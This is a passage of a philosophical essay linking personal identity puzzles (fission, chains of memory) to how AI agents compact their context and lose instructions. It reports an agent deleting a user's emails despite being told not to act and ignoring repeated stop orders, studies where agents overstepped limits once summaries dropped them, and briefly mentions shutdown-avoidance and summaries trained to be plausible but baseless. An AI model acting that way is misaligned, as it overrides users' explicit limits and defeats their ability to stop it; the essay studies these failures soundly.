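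Nozick's theory can also violate transitivity, depending on how we apply it. Suppose the operation is on Monday night. On Tuesday, Lefty has 90 per cent of the original man's features and Righty has 60 per cent, so Lefty is the closest continuer. That night an injury destroys half of Lefty's features. On Wednesday he still has enough of them to be the same person as Tuesday's Lefty, who was the original man. But he now has only 45 per cent of the original man's features, so if we compare Wednesday directly with Monday, Righty is the original man. To avoid this, a defender of Nozick can compare only neighbouring times and join the results into a chain. The chain cannot fork if each stage has at most one closest continuer and at most one closest predecessor.

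### What Lefty's existence is worth

The responses to fission differ as follows.

| Response | Is transitivity kept? | How many persons before fission? | Does survival depend on outside facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple occupancy (Lewis) | yes for identity, no for "stages of the same person" | two, or one if we count by identity at a time | no, but the number of persons depends on later events |
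| Non-branching clause (Gustafsson) | yes | one | yes, including later events |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | yes, if we compare only neighbouring times | one | yes |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | yes, with a suitable clause | one | identity does, but what matters does not |

Parfit thinks we can decide how to feel about fission without settling which description of it is right. If only the left half of the brain had survived, the original man would have woken up as Lefty and had everything that matters in survival. His relation to Lefty is the same when Righty wakes up too, so it still contains everything that matters, even if the original man is now neither of them. Parfit compares a man who regards division as death to someone who thinks the same of a drug that doubles his years of life. Division also gives him extra years, except that they run concurrently. Parfit says that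 to treat having two successors like having none is to "confuse nought with two".

In *Survival and Identity*, Lewis pointed out that this argument can be reversed: someone who is sure that identity is what matters can conclude that psychological links are not what matters. Parfit's best reason for arguing the other way is that, if identity requires that there be no branching, whether the original man is Lefty depends on what happens in another operating theatre. It is hard to believe that a surgeon's clumsiness there could give him everything he wanted from survival, when his relation to Lefty would be the same either way.

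One can still prefer not to divide. Parfit credits Michael Woods with suggesting that fission might bring too much rather than leave something out. Lefty and Righty would both want the original man's job, house and wife. Parfit thinks this could make division slightly worse than ordinary survival, but not nearly as bad as death. Likewise, being married twice may not be quite as good as being married once, but it is not the same as remaining single.

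Parfit's argument is much less persuasive to someone who agrees with Reid that the self is a simple thing. On that view, Lefty may have the patient's self in one case and lack it in the other, so the patient's relation to Lefty may not be the same in both. The patient would then have good reason to fear the operation, since he might not be either of the men who woke up, and neither of them could tell whether he was the patient.

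## How AI agents shorten their memories and what is lost

The people in the cases so far lose their memories through age, illness or surgery. AI agents on long tasks also lose much of the record of what they have done, but engineers decide when and how this happens.

An *AI agent* is a language model running inside a program that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files or sending email. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls the model "stateless". Its *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, so the model stores nothing from a file it reads. If the agent needs the file's contents later, the program has to give them to the model again.

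The program therefore keeps a running record of the user's instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, and every action and result. This record must fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. A single run of some of their tasks produces several hundred thousand tokens.

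The limit is abrupt. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 long lists of facts about drugs and asked it for individual entries. It answered every question correctly with 7,000 facts, which filled 97.5 per cent of its context window, but with 8,000 the request was too long and failed. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also warns that responses get worse as a conversation grows, which is a reason to shorten the record before it reaches the limit.

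*Compaction* means shortening a long record of an agent's past work, by deleting parts of it or summarizing it, so that the agent can continue. Some developers use the word only for summarizing.

### Deleting old text

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a shop's website and tells it not to touch the payment page. After several hundred steps, the record of the agent's work no longer fits in its context window.

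The simplest remedy is to delete the oldest text and keep the latest steps word for word. The user's request is usually the oldest text, so the instruction about the payment page would be among the first things deleted. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that kept only the five latest turns of a conversation. Instructions from the user's opening message almost never survived.

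A more selective method is to clear old tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic introduced this for developers in September 2025, in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. According to the current documentation, *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once the record exceeds 100,000 tokens. The program keeps the three latest results and replaces each older one with a placeholder. The agent's actions stay in the record, so it still shows that the agent opened a file but not what the file said. The agent can usually reopen the file or web page, although a web page may have changed since.

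A separate setting deletes the model's earlier reasoning but keeps its actions and replies. The reasons for them are lost unless the model also gave them in a reply. For example, the record might show that the agent tried a new image format and went back to the old one, but not why.

### Summaries that absorb earlier summaries

Most widely used agents rely on summaries. In the version Anthropic documents for developers to run in their own programs, the program checks the length of the record after each reply. When the record is too long, the program has the model summarize its work so far and replaces the entire record with the summary. The model then continues from there. In Anthropic's example, more than fifty exchanges shrink from nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The default instructions are to include the user's request and constraints, the work done, the reasons for decisions,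 the next steps and any promises to the user.

With this method, the model rewords or drops whatever it doesn't copy exactly. For example, "Do not touch the payment page" might become "payment page unchanged so far", which describes the work correctly but no longer forbids changing the page.

When the record fills up again, the model summarizes a text that begins with its previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that work this way. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the Codex prompt, which calls for a "handoff summary for another LLM". Anthropic's prompt calls for one that will allow "you (or another instance of yourself)" to resume.

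Developers can protect parts of the record from rewording. Anthropic now offers a form of compaction that keeps the latest turns word for word. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with summaries, keeps the original task and the last step. Keeping the original task would preserve the instruction about the payment page if it was in the original request, but not if the user added it halfway through.

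OpenAI's method keeps all the user's earlier messages verbatim and replaces the model's replies, actions and results with one encrypted item, according to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so a user cannot read it to check what is missing.

Some developers train models to summarize better. According to Salle and colleagues, the company Cursor includes summarizing in the training of its model Composer. *InftyThink* (2025) trains a model to reason in rounds, starting each round from its last summary. The summaries in its training examples are based on all the reasoning so far, rather than only the previous summary and the latest round. Without this, the model did worse because it gradually lost conclusions it still needed.

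Training can also introduce errors. *MaxIM* (2026) warns that if the reward depends only on how well a summary predicts the right answer, a model can learn to write plausible text with no basis in the record.

### Notes and searchable stores

An agent can also write notes to a file outside the context window. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude receives a warning when the program is about to clear old results, so it can save what it needs first. A note stays the same until the agent edits it. But the note is usually a paraphrase of what happened, and the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter.

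Notes also take up space in the window when the program loads them. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, starts a session with only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes from earlier sessions, whichever comes first. The rest stays in the file and doesn't affect the work unless the agent opens it.

A larger store needs a search system. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes a common one, in which software converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software fetches the few entries whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the context window. This works well for "What did we decide about the logo?" but badly for "What patterns do you see in our conversations?", because the second question is about the whole store.

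It also works badly when entries are nearly alike. Zahn and Chana's drug data include different figures for how strongly the same drug inhibits two different proteins. On sets of such near-duplicates, the top search result was right only 20 per cent of the time. Looking up entries by exact drug and protein solved the problem, but this works only if someone has stored the facts in that form.

| Method | Stays word for word | Changes its wording | Disappears from the model's view |
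|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the oldest text | latest steps | nothing | everything older |
| Clearing tool results | instructions, replies, actions and latest results | nothing | older results |
| Rolling summary | whatever the program protects or the model copies | whatever the summary paraphrases | the rest |
| Notes in files | notes, until the agent edits them | events, when the agent writes them up | whatever it did not note, and notes it does not load |
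| Searchable store | stored entries | nothing, if the store holds the original text | entries that the search does not return |

### Facts and progress

Zahn and Chana measured the loss of facts by asking Claude to compress 2,000 drug facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. Working from the summary, the model answered 40 per cent of questions about the facts correctly. For the other 60 per cent, it replied that it did not have the information rather than making up an answer.

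The 3,000-character summary could not have held most of the 2,000 facts, since at about 55 characters each, only 54 would fit in their original wording. The 40 per cent score therefore probably depends heavily on which facts the questions covered, and a different selection could have produced a much lower score.

A more practical test is whether an agent can finish its task after compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reduced the records of search, programming and office tasks to a tenth of their length. Accuracy afterwards averaged 56.7 per cent, ranging from 46.0 to 68.5 depending on which model wrote the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) adds that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the records grow, so it is hard to predict what an agent will lose.

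Salle and colleagues found less damage in long tasks where the agent saves its work to disk. They varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which made no measurable difference to the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored lower when compaction began early. On a task that involved reproducing the results of research papers, it scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later.

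Their explanation is that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files. A half-written program shows what the agent has built but rarely shows why the agent rejected another design. The evidence on whether losing such reasons does harm is mixed. When Salle and colleagues deleted the models' earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models' scores did not fall. The test used only three papers, with two runs of each.

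### Instructions

A user's instructions about how to work often leave no trace in the files. Wang and colleagues studied such instructions, which they call side constraints, for example "show me the draft before sending anything". They inserted 15 of them into conversations and agent records about 100,000 tokens long, then had several systems shorten the result. On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints survived. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on longer records, where it kept 98 per cent at best but only 6.7 per cent in another setting.

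Most of the inserted constraints were unrelated to the surrounding text, which may have made them easy to drop. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real software change requests, and no system kept more than 28.6 per cent of those.

Salle and colleagues found a much higher survival rate in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. Of 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, 81 per cent were still in the next summary. The rate is higher partly because this count includes descriptions of the product itself, which Wang and colleagues left out. Summaries dropped only 6.2 per cent of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The rest of the difference may come from the models, since Wang and colleagues mostly tested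 small or openly available ones.

Losing an instruction matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this in four kinds of task where agents had often overstepped their authority. Agents never did so when they had the full record or a shortened one that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do. When the shortened record left those limits out, they overstepped them in 87 per cent of cases. The tasks were ones where violations were likely, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

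### Summaries of summaries

A long task may involve dozens of compactions. If each one kept 90 per cent of the instructions at random, only 35 per cent would be left after ten. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that each summary works from the previous one, so it can only discard more. The agent cannot recover a lost fact from the summary, though it may find the fact again in a file.

Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual requirements into a simulated conversation about a software project, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. 91 per cent of the requirements remained after one round of compaction, 62 per cent after two, and 46 per cent after three. The model went on working with the usual settings and gave no sign that anything was missing.

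Salle and colleagues followed a longer series of summaries. Their agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no building on top of it, and no internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints.

About a third of the rules survived ten compactions, whereas less than 3 per cent would have survived if each compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first. One reason is that the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Salle and colleagues did not find that the missing rules led agents to cheat, because the cheating they observed began before the first compaction.

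Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of repeated summarizing from the effect of having little space. He built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that the lamps indicate the right settings for the dials. An agent that knew nothing usually failed, while one that received the rules in a note of at most 300 characters nearly always won. Each game had eight rounds, and Liu compared four ways of passing on what agents had learned from earlier rounds. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four rounds, out of a maximum of 5, for the ten games in which notes worked worst:

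| How knowledge passes from round to round | Score |
|---|---|
| A new agent each round gets a 300-character note based on the previous note and the latest round | 1.65 |
| A new agent each round gets a 300-character note based on the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| A new agent each round gets the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all the rounds and keeps its whole history | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm if the new one had the full record. Cutting the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. The differences were smaller across all 56 games, with scores of 4.41 for the single agent, 4.16 for notes based on the full record and 3.77 for notes based on earlier notes. All six models that Liu tested, including the stronger GPT-6 Astra, did worse with notes based on earlier notes than with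 their whole history.

If a rule of the game was stated correctly in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, it was stated correctly in the next note 89 per cent of the time. If a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. A chain of notes therefore preserves conclusions fairly well, but loses observations that would have made sense only alongside later ones. For example, an agent might notice a lamp blinking in round two and leave it out of the note because it seems unimportant. When another agent sees the same lamp blink in round five, it has nothing to compare it to.

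Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the context window and showing it to the model whenever it writes a new summary. Asking for better notes made little difference, although longer notes helped. Saving the record may not be enough on its own. Salle and colleagues gave agents a file containing their complete history, but the agents' results did not improve. These agents had to choose to open the file, whereas in Liu's experiment the model was shown the full record.

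Another option, used in *ConCise* (2026), is to add each new conclusion to a list and never rewrite the earlier ones, so they do not degrade from round to round. But the list keeps growing, and anything that did not count as a conclusion at the time is still lost.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. She ordered it to stop several times from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

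Goldman (2026) reported the incident in *Fortune* the same day, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

This is her own diagnosis, and she was not certain it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to a suggestion that other instructions had encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. She said she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something. The lost instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

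Wang and colleagues tested her explanation by recreating the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and the same summary prompt. They ran 100 sessions in which the user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", and in 30 sessions the agent deleted emails without permission. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 per cent), and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction had survived (8 per cent).

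Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy in which a small model reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of standing instructions, which the program attaches to every summary. In their main tests, the list captured between 90 and 95 per cent of the instructions. When a model then had to choose between two answers, one of which complied with the instruction, it chose that answer about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone and 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list attached. An agent may still not follow an instruction it can see. When the user in the inbox test repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

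## Whether a pruned or summarized AI memory forms a chain

Suppose the agent that is speeding up the shop's website works for a week, and the program shortens its record every few hours. By Friday the context window may contain nothing from Monday. Friday's agent is then related to Monday's as the general is to the boy. We can ask whether they are the same agent without assuming that AI systems are persons, since people argue in much the same way about ships and regiments.

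An agent's *state* is what its context window contains at one time. Two states have a direct link if the later one contains something that came from the earlier one, such as an instruction the agent received or the result of a test it ran. Three of the positions on Reid's argument then become rules about agents:

- On the *chain view*, two states belong to the same agent if an ordered chain joins them and each state in the chain shares enough with the next.
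- On the *threshold view*, they belong to the same agent if they directly share at least a fixed proportion of their contents, such as half.
- On the *non-transitive view*, which follows Strawson's reading of Locke, we have to ask about each act or instruction separately. The later agent is the one that ran a test if its state still includes that test.

### Deleting the oldest half

*Context Compaction Theory* mentions LangChain, a tool that developers can set to drop the oldest messages in a conversation. Suppose a program's context window holds 100 entries, and the program deletes the older half whenever the window is full. On Monday the window contains entries 1 to 100, on Tuesday 51 to 150, and on Wednesday 101 to 200. Monday and Tuesday share 50 entries, as do Tuesday and Wednesday, but Monday and Wednesday share none. These are the same proportions as in Berkeley's case of A, B and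 C.

On the chain view, one agent worked on all three days. If the threshold for being the same agent is half the memory entries, Monday's agent is the same as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is the same as Wednesday's, but Monday's is not the same as Wednesday's. Anyone who wants "same agent" to be transitive must give up the threshold. A defender of the non-transitive view can accept the result and explain it one memory entry at a time. Wednesday's agent is the one that ran Tuesday afternoon's tests, but not the one the user told on Monday to leave the payment page alone.

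### Losing a tenth at a time

Most compaction is less regular than this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state contains 100 details. Each compaction keeps each detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the agent then picks up about ten new ones. The probability that a detail survives *n* compactions is 0.9ⁿ.

| Compactions | Chance that a given detail survives | Same agent on the chain view? | Same agent if half must survive? |
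|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| 10 | 0.35 | yes | no |
| 20 | 0.12 | yes | no |
| 50 | 0.005 | yes | no |

Each state shares about 90 of its 100 details with the next, however long the task goes on, so the links in the chain never weaken. The threshold view again conflicts with transitivity, because the original state and the sixth share 53 details, as do the sixth and the twelfth, but the original and the twelfth share only 28.

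On the non-transitive view, the agent after twenty compactions is the original agent with respect to only about 12 of the original 100 details. Someone who thinks a single memory is enough, as Locke did in the case of Nestor, would count the later agent as the same as the original for much longer, since even after fifty compactions there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 details is left.

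Twenty compactions is a realistic number. When Salle and colleagues set compaction to begin at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models they tested averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run.

It is less realistic to assume that every detail has the same chance of being kept, because an agent can renew a detail by mentioning it again. Wang and colleagues found that agents working on real software requests sometimes restated a constraint. A program that kept only the five latest turns therefore retained 17.5 per cent of those constraints, compared with at most 0.4 per cent of the ones the researchers inserted into other records. An old soldier who tells the same story every year may likewise remember it long after he has forgotten the rest of the campaign.

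### Keeping the opening and losing the middle

Other programs keep the start of a conversation. *Context Compaction Theory* describes a setting in OpenAI's Assistants API that drops messages from the middle. This can keep the user's request and the latest steps while removing everything between them, which looks like the case of the Senile General.

The resemblance is usually incomplete. If the program removes the middle a little at a time, each state still overlaps with the next, and an ordered chain leads from midday to evening. Grice's pattern requires a sudden loss. For example, if the program crashes in the afternoon and restarts with only the user's opening request, the evening agent has the request that the morning agent received but nothing from midday. Ordered chains then lead from morning to both midday and evening, but not from midday to evening.

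The midday and evening agents are different if chains must be ordered, but an unordered chain, which goes back to the morning's request and then forward again, would make them the same agent. However, a developer could send that saved request to fifty computers at once, and unordered chains would then make all fifty agents one. Gustafsson raised this objection to unordered chains using replicas on the Moon and Mars, but such copying is ordinary for software.

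### Starting with an empty window

If a program restarts an agent without carrying anything over, nothing links the states before and after the restart. The case resembles Collins's man after his illness, and on all three views the restart produces a new agent.

A complete restart is rarer than it seems because many programs save the full transcript of a session. But the agent usually works only from the shortened record, because writing a fresh summary of the full history for every query would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* estimates that each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5.

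Whether a saved transcript keeps the chain intact depends on what it means for an agent to be *able* to remember. An agent that searches its transcript whenever a question comes up is like a general who needs only to meet the schoolmaster to remember the flogging. An agent that never opens the file is more like a general who has completely forgotten the flogging but owns a diary that describes it. If every saved transcript counted as memory, few agents would "absolutely" lose anything, and Reid's pattern would seldom arise. But any other agent with access to the file would then have the same memories.

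### Copying and merging

Suppose a developer saves an agent's state on Wednesday evening and loads it into two running agents. This is fission, and the two successors are even more alike than Lefty and Righty, because each has Wednesday's record word for word. A theory with a non-branching clause implies that neither is Wednesday's agent. Nozick's theory implies the same, because the two tie for closest continuer.

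Software makes the dependence on later events harder to ignore, because a saved state does not wear out and someone could load it again next year. Under Gustafsson's clause, reloading it would make Wednesday's agent a different agent from Thursday's, even if Thursday's had just carried on with the work. David Lewis would instead count a further agent that had existed all along, so nobody could know how many agents were at work on Wednesday until the last copy of the file was gone.

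Fusion occurs when a program merges several agents' summaries into one state. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. If a program later combined the copies' summaries, an ordered chain would lead from each copy to the combined agent. By transitivity, all seventeen would be the same agent, although none had seen what the others did.

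The copies also began from a single state, so the case resembles that of the man whose two halves surgeons reunite. Under Parfit's last clause, the agent before the copying would be the same as the combined agent, and the copies would be different agents. Under Gustafsson's clause, no two of them would be the same. On the threshold view, if the combined state drew equally on all seventeen summaries, each copy would supply about 6 per cent of it, far too little to count as the same agent. On the non-transitive view, the combined agent did everything its merged summary still includes, whichever copy did it.

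### Whether a summary is a memory

These verdicts assume that a summary can link two states as a memory does, and there is a good case for this. Leaving aside whether agents have experiences, a summary depends on what the earlier agent did, much as Shoemaker's quasi-memory requires. If the agent had kept the new image format instead of going back to the old one, the summary would normally have been different. The later agent also uses the summary much as people use memory, acting on its contents without looking for further evidence. On Parfit's wide version of his criterion, any reliable cause is good enough.

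One objection is that the summary may come from another model. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, write the summaries for larger ones. On the task of reproducing research papers, methods that discarded more, including this one, lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points and did not lower others. Developers can also replace the main model partway through a task. If a man's secretary wrote an account of his day and he read it the next morning, we would say he had learned what he did, not that he remembered it.

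A summary also reads like a report. "The new image format caused errors, so the old one is back in use" could be a note about anybody's work. An agent reading it is like the general reading about his own flogging in a punishment book. A defender can reply that the agent has no other way to retain its past, and that where the words come from matters less than how they depend on what happened. But testimony can depend on what happened just as reliably, and hearing about an event is still different from remembering it.

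On the chain view, an agent can survive any number of compactions if summaries count as memories. If they are only testimony, the agent ends whenever a summary replaces the whole record, but survives if the program is set to keep the latest turns word for word as well.

An agent's statements about its own memory do not help much. After Summer Yue's agent deleted emails from her inbox, she asked whether it remembered being told not to act. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces her question, which began "I asked you to not action on anything until I approve". According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question contained the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer even if its record kept nothing of the original. It may have been in the position of Parfit's climber,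 whose companion had told him about the shout.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

Even a complete record may not be enough for an agent to treat the past as its own. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user on Discord. In February 2026 it answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else, and said it could not send messages on Discord. The conversation history was intact, but the background instructions that described Paul were missing, because a fault made the program send them when it started a session but not when it resumed one.

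Fraile Navarro tried to recreate the fault in 40 sessions. In each, the agent received at least one automatic message to check for work, and then a greeting from a human. The agent showed some sign of the problem in 37 sessions, for example by treating Paul as a third party or failing to recognise that the user was talking to it. It showed none in 20 sessions that kept the description of Paul. Even without the description, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else when a long conversation with a human had come just before.

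Some agents went back to normal conversation after the user corrected them. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them, "who am I talking to right now?" One answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents in the comparison group, which still had the description, answered as Paul. He distinguishes an identity that is *represented* in an agent's record from one that is *enacted*, meaning the agent speaks from it as "I".

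The agent had a record of Paul's conversations but did not attribute them to itself. On Locke's view, this is a reason to say that Paul was no longer there. On the chain view, the record continued without a break, so the agent was still Paul and was mistaken about who it was. Reid would also have distinguished who someone is from who he says he is. For example, a man who insists after a concussion that he is his own brother is still the same man.

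Fraile Navarro warns developers not to treat an unbroken conversation as proof that the same agent is still active. This is sensible advice about behaviour, but an agent's answer to "who am I talking to?" depends heavily on its instructions, and the experiment does not settle whether the name or the record is the better guide to identity.

### The weights as a rival

Most of the confused agents called themselves Claude, the identity the model has from training. This suggests that an agent's identity might depend on its weights rather than its memory. If so, compaction cannot interrupt that identity, because the weights do not change when a program shortens the agent's record. Identity would also be transitive, because having the same weights is a transitive relation.

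Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid being shut down are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise will not remove this risk if the weights are the wrong thing to preserve. Ending one conversation doesn't threaten the copies of a model if they all share the same goals, but if each conversation has an agent with its own goals, preserving the weights does nothing for that agent.

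The main reply to the weights view is that the same weights run many agents at once. One may be deleting a stranger's email while another helps a student with algebra, and neither has any record of what the other is doing. Counting them as one agent resembles the soul theory that Locke attacked with the case of Nestor. Holly Lewis also points out in *Autoreflection* (2026) that two agents with identical weights can develop differently because they read different files.

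The weights are not necessary either, if an agent can continue after a change of model. *Context Compaction Theory* reports that agents often switch among several models. Suppose the shop's agent switches to another company's model on Wednesday and continues from the same record. On the weights view, a new agent has taken over, although the user may notice only a change of style. Foster describes an agent as a persistent loop that contains a model and accumulates a state as it works. On that description, the model is part of the agent, and the agent may survive the model's replacement.

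Someone who identifies the agent with the model's weights could still say that one agent is doing many things at once, like Parfit's student working on both halves of an exam question. But Geach argued that "the same" always means the same something. The agent deleting email and the agent teaching algebra are the same model but can still be different agents. If a user wants to know which agent received her instruction, naming the model doesn't answer her question, because agents that never received it run on the same model.

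### Proposals for agent identity

Some accounts of agent identity proposed in 2026 run into Reid's problem again. Menon writes that an agent before and after a summary "presents as two different entities". He means continuity of behaviour, values and knowledge, and does not claim that agents are conscious. He compares copying agents, merging them and updating their models to Parfit's cases of fission, fusion and gradual replacement.

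Menon's remedy is to store an agent's identity in several places, which he calls *identity anchors*. His program keeps a file describing the agent's character separate from the log of its work, and he suggests adding more files for learned procedures and relationships. If the log is lost, the character file remains. This would preserve what Quinton called continuity of character, but under a theory based only on memory, the agent would be in the same position as Collins's man if he had recovered with the same temperament but no memory of his past.

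Menon also formally defines two states of an agent as continuous if their responses differ by less than a threshold ε. He measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single yes-or-no question, if one state answers yes with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the divergence is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

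This relation is not transitive. Suppose Monday's agent answers yes 50 per cent of the time, Tuesday's 60 per cent and Wednesday's 70 per cent. The divergence is 0.020 between Monday and Tuesday, 0.023 between Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.087 between Monday and Wednesday. If ε is 0.03, each day's agent is continuous with the next day's, but Wednesday's is not continuous with Monday's.

Menon's method for detecting drift suggests a way to make identity transitive, because it compares every later state with one saved baseline. Suppose we count two states as the same agent when both are close enough to the baseline. If the first and second states meet this condition, and so do the second and third, then the first and third must meet it too. But two copies running at once would then be the same agent, and an agent that improved steadily would eventually stop counting as the same agent. The answer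 would also depend on when the developer happened to save the baseline.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, considers whether people who live with a robot for years still regard it as the same individual. Ru proposes that designers choose which memories to keep based on their importance to this judgment as well as their usefulness. For example, a robot might keep a family joke that has no bearing on any task. Ru thinks owners' judgments fall along a continuum from clear continuity to clear discontinuity. If so, these judgments are likely to behave like Parfit's connectedness, and an owner who accepts every small update might reject their combined result.

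In a proposal about accountability, Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human, from *thick* identity, which separates AI agents from one another so that penalties can influence the right one. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each is content as long as either succeeds, a court has to punish both. They conclude that the law should treat AI agents as separate where their goals are separate.

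They do not expect anyone to find those boundaries by inspection, so they propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and only actions bearing its digital certificate would count as its own. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, because they could otherwise lose the company's money. An A-corp would keep its identity through any amount of compaction, like Reid's regiment. Reid would have said that we call this identity only for convenience of speech, but it is enough for a court to collect a debt.

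Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further and proposes a social contract between people and AI systems. She argues that future models will be genuine agents if they have continuity over time and stable personalities. A contract with them would face the same difficulty as the marriage vows of the man with dementia, because an agent might make a promise and have no record of it when the time came to keep it.

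### What agents have posted about compression

AI agents have written about these questions too. Holly Lewis studied posts from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and found that the ship of Theseus came up in 858 posts and comments. One agent, eudaemon_0, described itself as "a new process wearing a dead process's memories like a hand-me-down jacket". Another, Ronin, wrote in a post called "Every summary is a funeral" that deciding what to keep is "an identity choice", and advised other agents to make it before the context window fills up.

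An agent called void_watcher posted an invented language with four words for "I". They refer to the present session, a single copy among several running at once, the weights, and an "I" reconstructed from a summary. Such a language would prevent some confusion by letting a speaker say, for example, that only the "I" of the session received an instruction, not the "I" of the weights.

Ronin also suggested that an agent can test whether it is the same self as an earlier process by looking at a decision that process made and asking whether it would have done the same. If the agent agrees, "that nod is the self". This resembles Winkler's idea that people have some authority over which acts are their own. But the test is too easy to pass, since a general could read about Caesar's decisions and agree with every one without being Caesar.

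These posts are poor evidence of what agents would write without encouragement. People could pose as agents on Moltbook, although Lewis focused on accounts that replied faster than a person could type. The standard character file for OpenClaw agents also includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Lewis thinks the reflective tone probably comes from files like this one.

### Whether the later agent is bound

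The lost instruction is a good test of these views because the answer has practical consequences. In one of Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions, the summary left out the instruction not to act yet and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails.

Wang and colleagues define an instruction of this kind as one that applies until the user revises or withdraws it, or until the situation it was meant for ends. Under this definition, forgetting the instruction does not end it. The chain view easily explains this if summaries count as links. In that case, the agent that deleted the emails is the agent that received the instruction, so it is still bound, just as a man still owes a loan he has forgotten.

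On the non-transitive view, the later agent is not the one that received the instruction, because its state retains nothing of the instruction. It therefore did not disobey the user, even though it did something she had forbidden. On the threshold view, a summary may preserve so little of a long record that the agent after compaction is a different one, even if the summary includes the instruction. The new agent would then be reading an instruction given to a different agent.

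However, the user's complaint does not depend on any of this, because she had not given anyone permission to delete her email. If a locum doctor takes over a patient who has refused a certain drug, the refusal applies to the locum too, whether or not the previous doctor wrote it down. An agent that takes over a task also takes over its limits. Likewise, if a developer loads Wednesday's state into two agents, both should leave the payment page alone, even if a non-branching clause means that neither is the agent the user spoke to.

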